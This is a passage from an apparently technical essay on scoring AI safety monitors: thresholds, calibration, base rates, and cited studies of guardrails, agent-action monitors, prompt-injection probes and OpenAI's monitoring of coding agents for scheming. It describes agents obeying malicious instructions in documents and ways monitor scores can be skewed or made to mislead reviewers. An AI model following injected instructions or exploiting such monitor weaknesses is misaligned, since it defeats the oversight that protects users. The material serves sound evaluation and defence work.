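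*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that checks text and images. It put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so an overseer who acts at 10% would make almost exactly the same decisions with it as one who acts at 25%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its usual recall.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing reasoning. ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL were nearly equal on F1 (77.3% and 76.6%) when judging whether a model's response was harmful. But ResponseGuard's scores were better spread, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

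However, ResponseGuard raised many false alarms when Na used it to check answers sentence by sentence. With a 50% threshold, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, it would cut off about 30 harmless answers for every harmful one. The chance of a false alarm grows with each sentence checked, as it does with each step an agent takes.

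### Good rankings at the wrong cut-off

Monitor C, which ranks actions as well as B but scores the dangerous ones too low, closely resembles a real monitor for AI agents. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) built that monitor by combining several signals and tested it on 200 recorded cases, 160 of which contained an attack. Its AUROC was 0.999, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it classified only 20% of cases correctly, the same share as a monitor that flags nothing would. At a threshold of 0.453, it classified 98% correctly.

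Sinha found the second threshold using the labels of the same 200 cases, so it might not work as well on new ones. But calculating the expected cost from the unadjusted scores would have shown that the default threshold was bad.

The definition of danger matters as much as the cut-off. Agents often read documents that contain malicious instructions, and they obey only some of them. Sinha trained a probe to separate cases where the agent obeyed from all other cases, including ones with no attack. Before the agent acted, the probe flagged all 141 cases where the agent went on to obey, but it also flagged all 99 where the agent saw malicious instructions and ignored them, and 18 of 40 with no attack. The probe had mostly learned to recognise attacks, whether or not the agent obeyed.

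A probe that Sinha trained only on cases with an attack predicted whether the agent obeyed with an AUROC of 0.853. But to catch 90% of the cases in which the agent obeyed, the probe had to flag 34% of the cases in which the agent didn't. That rate would be a problem for a team that wants to block only harmful actions, although a team that wants to know about every attempted attack might not count those flags as errors.

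Monitors with the same F1 can also differ in how they respond to plans. Hossain and colleagues used 128 synthetic plans to compare their agent monitor with a version that used only fixed rules. Both had an F1 of 0.949 for separating safe plans from unsafe ones, but the full monitor chose the right response (allow, block, ask for confirmation or ask for a revision) for 64% of plans, compared with 37% for the rules alone. Changing the monitor's two risk thresholds affected only which response it chose and left F1 unchanged.

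### When the prompt names the costs

A language model that serves as a monitor may be told how bad each type of error is. This information should change its threshold for acting but not its estimate of the probability of danger. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that review code: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5. The models judged 720 proposed software changes, half of which had failed automated tests.

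Kudum and colleagues gave each model the same change and evidence under two prompts. In one, they told the model that approving a faulty change was as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave it a threshold of 50%. In the other, they told it that approving a faulty change was ten times as bad, and gave it the matching threshold of 9.1%. The stated probability of failure differed between the prompts by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

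Some of that movement was ordinary variation between repeated calls with the same prompt, but for three of the four models the shift was clearly larger than that variation, by 4 to 7 points. The result for DeepSeek was uncertain. In a smaller matched set, three models gave lower probabilities of failure on average when the prompt said that approving a faulty change was worse. Mistral repeated the threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases where the evidence looked favourable.

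The next table shows the resulting loss for each pair of changes, one faulty and one good, when approving the faulty one adds 10 to the loss and rejecting the good one adds 1. Rejecting everything gives a loss of 1.

| Model | Its own decision | 9.1% threshold applied to its probability | Same threshold, probability from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
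| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Applying the threshold in code helped only slightly when the probability came from the prompt with unequal costs. Most of the improvement came from using the probability given under the other prompt. Even then, no model did better than rejecting every change, and the models approved very few changes. Of the four models, GPT-5.5 had the best Brier score when asked only for a probability, but the highest loss when the prompt stated unequal costs.

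Kudum and colleagues changed the costs and the stated threshold together, so it isn't clear which change moved the probabilities. Code review also differs from detecting dangerous actions. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a monitor calibrated under one prompt will stay calibrated when someone adds the costs to it. It is safer to ask the monitor only for a probability, apply the threshold in separate code, and test the exact prompt that will be used.

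### What developers report about deployed monitors

Developers of large commercial systems use much stricter cut-offs than the 1% and 5% false-alarm rates common in research. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that blocks help with weapons of mass destruction and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That is 500 flags per million conversations, compared with about 10,000 for a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate.

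Cunningham and colleagues kept the flag rate low by using two stages with different thresholds. In one version, a classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. The first stage needed high recall but could have many false alarms, because its flags led only to another check. The final system replaced the first classifier with a probe.

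Anthropic measured the other side of the tradeoff by hiring people to attack the system. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and five in 569,000 attempts against the version with two language-model classifiers. For the final system, more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are more realistic than detection rates on old attacks, but they don't give the share of dangerous requests that the system misses, so an outsider can't calculate its expected loss at any threshold.

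Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed for Gemini, come closer to scoring monitors by the consequences of their errors. They use a weighted sum of error rates to choose the cut-off, then report the same sum on separate test data. For a given base rate, this is in effect R(c) at a single value of c.

### No test yet with a threshold-weighted score

Nobody appears to have published a test that applies a threshold-weighted score to an AI safety monitor, though some monitors seem well suited to one. For example, *FlexGuard* (2026), a content moderator, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and suggests cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. When a developer has labelled examples, it instead chooses the cut-off with the best F1 by default, which reintroduces the threshold implicit in F1.

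Gao tried something similar to a band score by training a monitor on partial AUROC, counting only false-alarm rates up to 10%. The monitor predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% budget caught 57% instead of 72%, and Gao had already seen the test results when trying this method. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on part of the curve reliably helps.

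Evaluators could calculate a bounded Brier score from many existing tests if they had calibrated probabilities and a realistic base rate. They would still learn little about monitors for the newest agents. Tehabsim and colleagues used four language models from 2023 and 2024, each with only seven or eight billion parameters, and the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors. Some attack families had fewer than 50 prompts, so their detection rates have wide margins of error.

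The labels are another weakness. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only three met the stricter standard of practically helping someone cause harm. They therefore counted how many attack prompts each detector caught, without claiming that every catch prevented harm. A cost ratio based on the damage from a successful attack would overstate the harm from missing most of those prompts.

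## Whether the thresholds at which people act can be known, and should be used

A threshold-weighted score can be no better than the thresholds it uses. The invented agent's overseers act at probabilities between 10% and 25%, but companies that run real monitors mostly publish their rules in words, such as "imminent and credible risk", without giving a probability. An evaluator can try to infer one from reviewers' past decisions. Even if that estimate is exact, the reviewers may be using the wrong threshold.

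### Rules written in words

OpenAI sorts alerts about its own coding agents by severity. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. A language model read each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned it a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

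That is at most about one session in 10,000, which indicates the reviewers' workload but not their threshold. A severity level can also mix how likely misconduct is with how bad it would be. A moderate alert might mean a near-certain breach of a minor rule or a small chance of something much worse. OpenAI can't yet measure with confidence how many real cases the monitor misses, so nobody can use its errors to work out how bad misses and false alarms would have to be to justify its cut-off.

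OpenAI has since changed when people intervene. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole task and, like the one in *Path to Astra*, can pause the task for the user to check. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. If each layer passes on only some of its cases, people see a highly selected sample.

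OpenAI's rule for calling the police is better known because of a case in which it didn't call them. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). OpenAI banned the account. Months later its owner carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

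O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in it. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a conversation could qualify for referral even if the user didn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria.

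This could reflect a lower threshold or a better way of estimating risk. If reviewers would have given the account a 5% chance of leading to violence under either set of criteria, the threshold has fallen from above 5% to 5% or lower. Alternatively, the threshold may be unchanged, and reviewers who no longer look for a stated target might now put the same conversation at 20%. An evaluator would need to know which happened, because a lower threshold makes the monitor's accuracy at low probabilities matter more, while a better way of estimating risk doesn't change the weights.

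O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. In its April policy, OpenAI keeps the words "imminent and credible" and says that investigators assess the risk with "structured criteria", but gives no probabilities.

In the most recent change, on October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

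A count of referrals is weak evidence about a threshold, because it rises if the threshold falls but also if violent conversations become more common or the monitor gets better at finding them. The share of the least worrying referrals that turned out to involve a real threat would be better evidence, since those cases were close to the threshold. Anthropic has disclosed even less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two police referrals by the company within six weeks, with no published threshold for either.

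### Estimating the weights from logs

Where the rule isn't a number, past decisions might supply one. Suppose each reviewer sees the monitor's probability p for a case and steps in if p is at or above a personal threshold T. Let G(p) be the share of cases with score p in which the reviewer steps in. If thresholds vary independently of the cases, then

G(p) = P(T ≤ p),

the share of reviewers whose threshold is p or lower. The slope of G at any score gives the density of thresholds there, and an evaluator can use that slope as the weight w(p) in a threshold-weighted score. (If errors do more harm in some reviewers' cases than in others', their thresholds should count for proportionally more.)

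Here is an invented log with 100 cases at each of six scores.

| Monitor's score | Cases acted on | Share of thresholds between this score and the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | – |
| 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 15% | 50 | 30% |
| 20% | 80 | 30% |
| 25% | 90 | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 10% |

70% of the thresholds lie in the band from 10% to 25%, 20% lie below it and 10% lie above it. If they are spread evenly within each step, the average threshold is 15.5%. The cost curves of monitors B and D are straight lines from 5% to 30%, so the weighted average of R(c) is its value at 15.5%. That is 0.00555 for B and 0.00634 for D. B's lead is somewhat bigger than it was with an even weight on the band.

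The individual weights are rough. With 100 cases per score, each of the two 30% figures has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The average threshold is much more precise, with a margin of about 0.8 points, and the choice between B and D depends only on this average. Both margins assume that the 600 decisions are independent. If two people made all of them, the results mostly reflect how those two people decide.

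### What reviewers know that the score leaves out

The method fails when reading a case gives reviewers information the monitor didn't have. Suppose every reviewer has a threshold of 15% and the monitor is calibrated. Reading a case reveals either that it is harmless or that it has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Then a quarter of the cases scored at 10%, and half of those scored at 20%, must have the 40% chance. Reviewers act on exactly these cases, so the log will give G(10%) = 25%, G(20%) = 50% and G(40%) = 100%. Thresholds will appear to be spread evenly from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20%, even though every reviewer's threshold is 15%.

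Call workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined decisions on 11,802 reports. Because a software fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, the researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

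Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

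An evaluator who treated these rates as G(p) would conclude that three workers in ten will investigate anything and that a third won't act even on a mandatory label. A better explanation is that the workers had listened to the call and could look up the family's records themselves. Their overrides contained real information. Of the reports they investigated in that middle range, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. (Only investigated reports have this outcome, so it can't show how many dismissed families needed help.)

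A threshold estimated from the hotline's logs would also be misleading because it would partly reflect staffing. Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many as its resources allow. If the agency hired more investigators, the apparent threshold would fall even if nobody had changed their mind about the harm of a missed case. The same problem arises with any fixed review budget.

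The tool also changed workers' decisions. For reports that met the mandatory standard, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% once workers could see a score. Thresholds estimated while one monitor is running may therefore not hold once another monitor replaces it.

The county also did not assign calls at random. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the calls each worker received depended on their shift, and that different kinds of call come in at different times. If the most cautious worker is also on duty when the most serious calls arrive, researchers can't use a log to separate the worker's caution from the seriousness of the calls.

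With AI monitors, data on low thresholds is also missing, because reviewers never see cases below the alert line. Suppose the dashboard in the invented example displays only actions scored at 10% or more. The evaluator can then tell from the log that 20% of thresholds are at or below 10%, but not where they fall in that range, so the average threshold could be anything from 14% to 16%. This doesn't affect the choice between B and D, since D is not better at any threshold below 20%. It could affect the choice between A and B, because A is better for anyone who would act below 2.2%. The team could collect the missing data by mixing a random sample of low-scored actions into the review queue.

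Asking reviewers for their own estimate of the danger before they decide would also help. In the example with equal thresholds, they would report 0% or 40% and act only at 40%, so the evaluator would correctly but imprecisely place the threshold between the two. OpenAI's paused sessions could produce similar data if the company recorded the monitor's score, the user's own estimate and the user's choice together.

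### Reviewers who disagree and tire

Even with perfect records, reviewers may not share a threshold or keep the same one all day. Turan studied both problems using 125 actions by coding agents, but no human reviewers. Turan hand-labelled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three language-model personas, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, then labelled the same actions.

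The personas' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), and the pragmatic persona was the outlier. It called 87 actions safe and would have sent 38 to a person, while the cautious persona called only 45 safe and would have sent 80.

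Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for risk. But some of the disagreement comes from asking whether an action "needs approval", which is a decision that depends on the persona's tolerance for risk as well as on the facts. An evaluator who used the majority label as the outcome would reward monitors for sharing the majority's threshold. Risk tolerance affects the answer less if the question is whether a command would delete data that nobody could restore. Two reviewers can agree on that answer and still disagree about how likely such a loss has to be before they step in.

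Thresholds can differ widely within one system. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating an action that is safe or should be blocked, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. These penalties imply that a person should step in at about a 17% chance that an action needs approval, but at a 2% chance that it should be blocked. The best policy was to escalate almost everything, though Turan chose the penalties and says that a less extreme ratio would change this result. The mix of actions also favored escalation, since two-thirds of them weren't safe.

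In the simulation of a tiring reviewer, escalating every action let more dangerous actions through than escalating 64% of them. The same pattern held at other levels of stamina. When the reviewer stayed fully reliable for only 10 cases, 69% of dangerous actions got through under full escalation and 56% at the best escalation rate. When the reviewer stayed fully reliable for 50 cases, the figures were 39% and 22%. Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer never errs, and expects real reviewers to miss more.

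Fatigue would also distort a log of reviewers' decisions. Suppose tired reviewers in the invented example let through a fifth of the cases they would normally act on. G would then level off at 80% instead of 100%, and an evaluator would wrongly infer that a fifth of the reviewers tolerate a 30% chance of danger. A threshold estimated from the first hour of each shift would be closer to the level of risk at which reviewers think they should act.

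### When people act at the wrong probability

An evaluator who manages to measure when reviewers act may find that they do so at 25%, although the harms of false alarms and misses imply a threshold of 10%. The evaluator then has to decide which threshold to use. Medicine mostly avoids this situation by taking its thresholds from guidelines and interviews, so the thresholds for tamoxifen, for instance, don't show when doctors actually prescribe it.

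With a threshold of 10%, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1 and a miss has a loss of 0.9. An action with a 15% chance of being dangerous should then be reviewed, because its expected loss is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is left alone and 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 if it is reviewed. However, reviewers who act at 25% will leave it alone if the monitor reports the true 15%, but will review it if the monitor reports 26%.

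So a monitor judged by the loss that actually results gets a better score for reporting 26% than for reporting 15%, which means the score is no longer proper. The monitor gains by exaggerating the danger q of any action for which q lies between 10% and 25%. The gain is q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q − c. At 15% it is 0.05, and just below 25% it is almost 0.15. If reviewers were too cautious instead, and acted at 5%, the monitor would gain by understating dangers between 5% and 10%.

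A score that applies a threshold t is proper only if it penalizes false alarms and misses in the ratio t to 1 − t. At 25% that ratio is 1 to 3, but the actual losses here are in the ratio 1 to 9. An evaluator can make the score proper by basing both the threshold and the penalties on 10%, or both on 25%, but neither version measures the losses that result from the reviewers' decisions.

The choice matters for the invented monitors, as a sharper version of B shows. This version splits the 200 actions that B scores at 30% into 120 at 40% (48 of them dangerous) and 80 at 15% (12 dangerous). It is calibrated and gives more information than B. The figures below are losses per 10,000 actions.

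| How the evaluator scores | B | Sharper B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 10%, costs to match | 50 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Threshold 25%, costs to match | 65 | 57 | 56.3 |
| Reviewers act at 25%, real costs | 50 | 54 | 67.5 |

D ranks first in the second row, although it does the most harm of the three with these reviewers and costs. Such misranking is the main danger in taking weights straight from a log. Weighting by the slope of G assumes that a reviewer who acts at 25% thinks a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, when the reviewer may just be busy or unused to probabilities.

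The last row gives the actual loss, but the sharper monitor scores worse on it because of its extra information. Reviewers ignore the 80 actions at 15%, which adds 80 × 0.05 = 4 to the loss. The developer could avoid this increase by reporting 26% for all of them, much as the Australian forecasters raised probabilities to trigger an icon.

### Changing the rule or scoring the parts separately

The most direct remedy is to change what the reviewers do. The monitor still reports 15%, and separate software puts every action at 10% or above in the review queue. The first and last rows of the table then agree, and the developer has no reason to exaggerate. With the sharper version of B, this adds 80 reviews per 10,000 actions, 68 of them false alarms.

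However, the evaluator should first check that the reviewers are wrong. If they stop only 40% of the dangerous actions they see, for example, the right threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The reviewers would also be right if actions that the monitor scores at 25% were dangerous only 10% of the time. Experienced reviewers might have adjusted to either fact without calculating a threshold.

New rules don't always change behaviour. Workers in Allegheny County dismissed a third of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Stricter enforcement would have brought their decisions closer to the rule, but it would also have prevented some overrides that corrected the tool's mistakes. A rule that sets when a person must review a case, but lets that person decide what to do, keeps most of the benefits of both enforcement and overrides.

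The other remedy is to keep two scores. The evaluator gives the monitor a proper score, such as the bounded Brier score, over the thresholds justified by the losses from each kind of error. The whole system, which includes the reviewers and the display they work from, is scored on the actual losses from its final decisions. When the justified threshold is 10% but reviewers act at 25%, the sharper version of B gets a monitor score of 50 and a system score of 54. The difference of 4 comes from the reviewers' habit, and replacing the monitor with an even sharper one might not reduce it.

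The system can also do better than the monitor's score suggests, because reviewers have information of their own. The hotline workers used theirs when they investigated families whose displayed risk was too low. A monitor that detects things reviewers would overlook could therefore be more useful than one with a slightly better score that mostly repeats what they can already see. Only a test that includes reviewers would show this difference.

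Choosing a monitor by its actual losses is still reasonable in one situation, when the candidates are finished products, their developers can't adjust them to the score, and the reviewers won't change soon. The team should then install whichever monitor works best with its current reviewers. In the example, that is the original B, by 4 per 10,000 actions. This choice gives up information to suit the reviewers' habit, so the team should compare the monitors again if that habit changes.

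Thresholds justified by costs are a better basis for weighting a score than thresholds inferred from logs of reviewers' decisions. The logs are useful mainly as a check. If the costs imply a threshold of 10% and the log suggests that reviewers act at 25%, someone should ask the reviewers why, and their answer may well change the cost estimate.

A justified threshold depends on judgements about harm, which people can also dispute. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees reportedly urged OpenAI to report the account. The company argued that too many reports could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). A mistaken referral could do even more damage. Rijo describes a Brazilian man who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about his chats to the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt. Most of the people harmed by a missed or mistaken referral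 would be outside the company that sets the threshold.

That is an argument for setting such thresholds in public. A post on michaelgeist.ca (2026), a Canadian law professor's site, argues that companies should have to disclose their standards for escalation and how often they report users, and that the government should develop uniform standards if the companies' own prove too strict. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would do part of this. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require operators of large chatbot services to publish safety plans. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the plans would have to describe any protocol for escalating serious risks to the police and state how often the operator does so. The regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according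 to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. If that guidance included worked cases with the estimated probability of violence in each, evaluators would have a threshold they could use.

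## Rare dangers, missing labels and changed base rates

Once overseers have chosen a band of thresholds, an evaluator still has to estimate the average loss within it. This requires labelled cases, which are scarce for monitors of rare dangers. Most available labels come either from test sets in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic or from alerts that somebody chose to check.

### How many cases a score needs

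If a monitor catches 60 of 100 dangerous test cases, the standard error of that 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives similar margins for programs that scan agents' transcripts, and warns that finding 100 real positives may be the harder part. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample needs about a million cases to include 100 dangerous ones.

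Safe cases are plentiful, but measuring a low false-positive rate (FPR) requires many of them. If the true FPR is 0.1%, a test on 500 safe cases will produce no false alarms 61% of the time, and a single false alarm will give an estimate of 0.2%. A test with no false alarms rules out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule of 4 ÷ (r²p) safe cases, where p is the FPR and r is the acceptable relative error. By this rule, measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within half its value takes 16,000 safe cases, and to within a quarter takes 64,000.

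The uncertainty grows when the evaluator also uses the safe cases to set the cut-off. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screen for genetic sequences, tested on 100 sequences that it should flag and 100 harmless ones. The screen had an AUROC of 0.992, and with one false alarm allowed, it caught 63% of the sequences it should flag. The reported 95% interval for that catch rate runs from 45% to 98%. This is wider than the interval of about 54% to 72% from a simple calculation, because the cut-off depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless sequences and because many of the sequences are related.

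Related cases also make a monitor's measured catch rate less precise. If the 100 dangerous cases come from ten attack families, and the monitor catches either all or none of each family, the evaluator has only ten independent observations. The standard error of the 60% is then about 15 points instead of 5. For families whose cases are only partly correlated, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adds the covariance between cases in the same cluster.

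All of these errors also affect a band score. Over 10,000 independent actions, monitor B's average loss at thresholds between 10% and 25% is 0.00575, with a standard error of 0.00056. Monitor B has 140 false alarms and only 40 misses, but the misses contribute 86% of the variance because each one has a much larger loss.

### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

An evaluator can reduce the error by running both monitors on the same actions, because some of the luck in the sample then affects both equally. The variance of the difference between two losses is

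Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The more often the monitors make the same mistakes, the larger the covariance between their scores and the smaller the standard error of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that they increase statistical power without requiring more data.

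D's average loss over the band is 0.00044 higher than B's. If the evaluator tested each monitor on its own 10,000 actions, the standard error of that difference would be 0.00090. If both monitors score the same actions, and B catches everything that D catches, the standard error falls to 0.00053. Pairing then reduces the error almost as much as tripling the data would. It helps less if the two monitors catch different attacks.

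Even so, B's lead is smaller than its standard error. An evaluator with no other information should give B about an 80% chance of being the better monitor. Making the lead twice its standard error would take about 59,000 actions, including about 590 dangerous ones. Rejecting A is much easier, since B's lead over A is already nearly four standard errors.

### What a narrow band throws away

Only 175 of the 10,000 actions affect that comparison of B and D. These are 35 dangerous actions that only B catches and 140 safe ones that only B flags. On every other action, the two monitors' scores are on the same side of the band, so clipping makes them equal. Differences outside the band may not matter to these overseers, but they can still indicate which monitor is more accurate in general.

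A weaker version of B shows how much precision this loses. It fails to flag 50 of the 200 actions that B flags, including 15 dangerous ones. It scores the other 150 at 30% and all remaining actions at 0.56%, so it is still calibrated. The original does better on all three measures, but the amount of data needed to detect the difference varies by measure.

| Measure | B's lead | Standard error with 10,000 actions | Actions needed for a lead of two standard errors |
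|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.073 | 0.018 | 2,400 |
| Full-range Brier score | 0.00044 | 0.00020 | 8,500 |
| Average R(c), 10% to 25% | 0.00063 | 0.00034 | 11,500 |

(These are approximate figures for paired comparisons. The first is the roughest, because 2,400 actions would include only about 24 dangerous ones.)

AUROC needs the least data because it gives almost no weight to the original's 35 extra false alarms. In the band score, those false alarms cancel half the benefit of the 15 extra catches, which leaves a smaller difference to detect. The band score needs about a third more data than the Brier score here. It would need far more if the monitors differed mainly in whether they scored actions at 40% or 80%, since that difference doesn't affect the band score.

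But a precise estimate doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. On the same 10,000 actions, monitor A's AUROC is higher than B's by about 4.5 standard errors, although A is useless to anyone whose intervention threshold is in the band. Collecting more data would only make the evaluator more confident in choosing the wrong monitor.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about simulations in which Lerch and colleagues found weighted scores no better than unweighted ones at telling forecasts apart. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that the simulations left out the case weighting is meant for. The competing forecasts were either correct outside the region of interest or about as wrong there as inside it. Weighting is useful when one forecast is better inside the region and worse outside it, because an unweighted score may then choose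 the other. B and D are such a case, since D has the better full-range Brier score.

Rarity also makes AUROC harder to estimate precisely. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) considers a model of deterioration in Covid patients with an AUROC of 0.77. Because 43% of the patients deteriorated, 347 patients were enough for a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide. By the same formula, a monitor with that AUROC would need about 8,600 cases for an interval of that width if 1% were dangerous, and about 850,000 if 1 in 10,000 were.

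Checking calibration inside the band takes still more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from 0% to about 30%. Someone with a sample that small couldn't tell whether a score of 5% belonged below the band or above it. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, though Riley and colleagues prefer a calculation tailored to the model.

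### When the base rate changes

Evaluators often get round the shortage of dangerous cases by building a test set that is half dangerous. A monitor calibrated on such a test set will badly overstate the danger in real traffic. If the base rate changes from π to π′, a calibrated probability p becomes p′, where

p′ ÷ (1 − p′) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [π′ ÷ (1 − π′)] ÷ [π ÷ (1 − π)].

On the balanced test set, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If 1 real case in 10,000 is dangerous, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9,999. The odds for a case with that score then become 99/9,999, a probability of about 1%, which is far below the intervention band of 10% to 25%. The whole band corresponds to test-set scores between 99.91% and 99.97%, so a monitor that rounds its scores to whole percentages can't show which cases fall within it.

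To correct the test set, the evaluator can first adjust each score with the odds formula, then weight each dangerous case by π′ ÷ π and each safe case by (1 − π′) ÷ (1 − π). The evaluator can then calculate the band score as usual.

Take a test set of 500 dangerous and 500 safe actions. The monitor scores 300 actions at 99%, of which 297 are dangerous, and the other 700 at 29%, of which 203 are dangerous. For the invented agent, with its base rate of 1%, these scores become 50% and 0.41%. Each dangerous action has a weight of 0.02 and each safe one a weight of 1.98. At a threshold of 15%,

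R(0.15) = 0.15 × (3 × 1.98 ÷ 1,000) + 0.85 × (203 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0043,

compared with 0.0085 for no monitor. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the scores of 99% would become 1%, nobody in the band would act, and the monitor would have no value to them.

Reweighting doesn't add information. The three safe actions that the monitor scored at 99% now stand for 59 false alarms per 10,000 actions, but a count of three is so uncertain that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 174. The share of flagged actions that are dangerous could therefore be anywhere from 25%, the top of the intervention band, to 83%.

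The correction allows the proportion of dangerous cases to change, but it is valid only if the dangerous and safe cases in the test each resemble their real counterparts. This condition failed for the jailbreak detectors, which scored real users' harmless prompts higher than the tidy harmless prompts in the test. A new kind of attack would also violate it.

The formula is sometimes the wrong correction. Suppose an agent starts working on production servers more often. Dangerous actions become more common because the agent runs more risky commands, but the chance that any particular command is dangerous may stay the same. The monitor's probabilities are then still right, and adjusting them would introduce an error. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) distinguish this case from the one where the formula applies. They argue that the formula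 usually suits diagnosis, because a disease produces its symptoms in much the same way wherever it occurs.

Their paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposes a metric for evaluators who know the cost ratio but not the base rate. The evaluator chooses the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and the metric averages net benefit between them, with equal weight on equal steps in log-odds. A range of base rates corresponds to a band of monitor scores, so the same clipping method works. For someone who acts at a probability of 15%, base rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 correspond to monitor scores from 99.94% down to 94.6% on a balanced test set.

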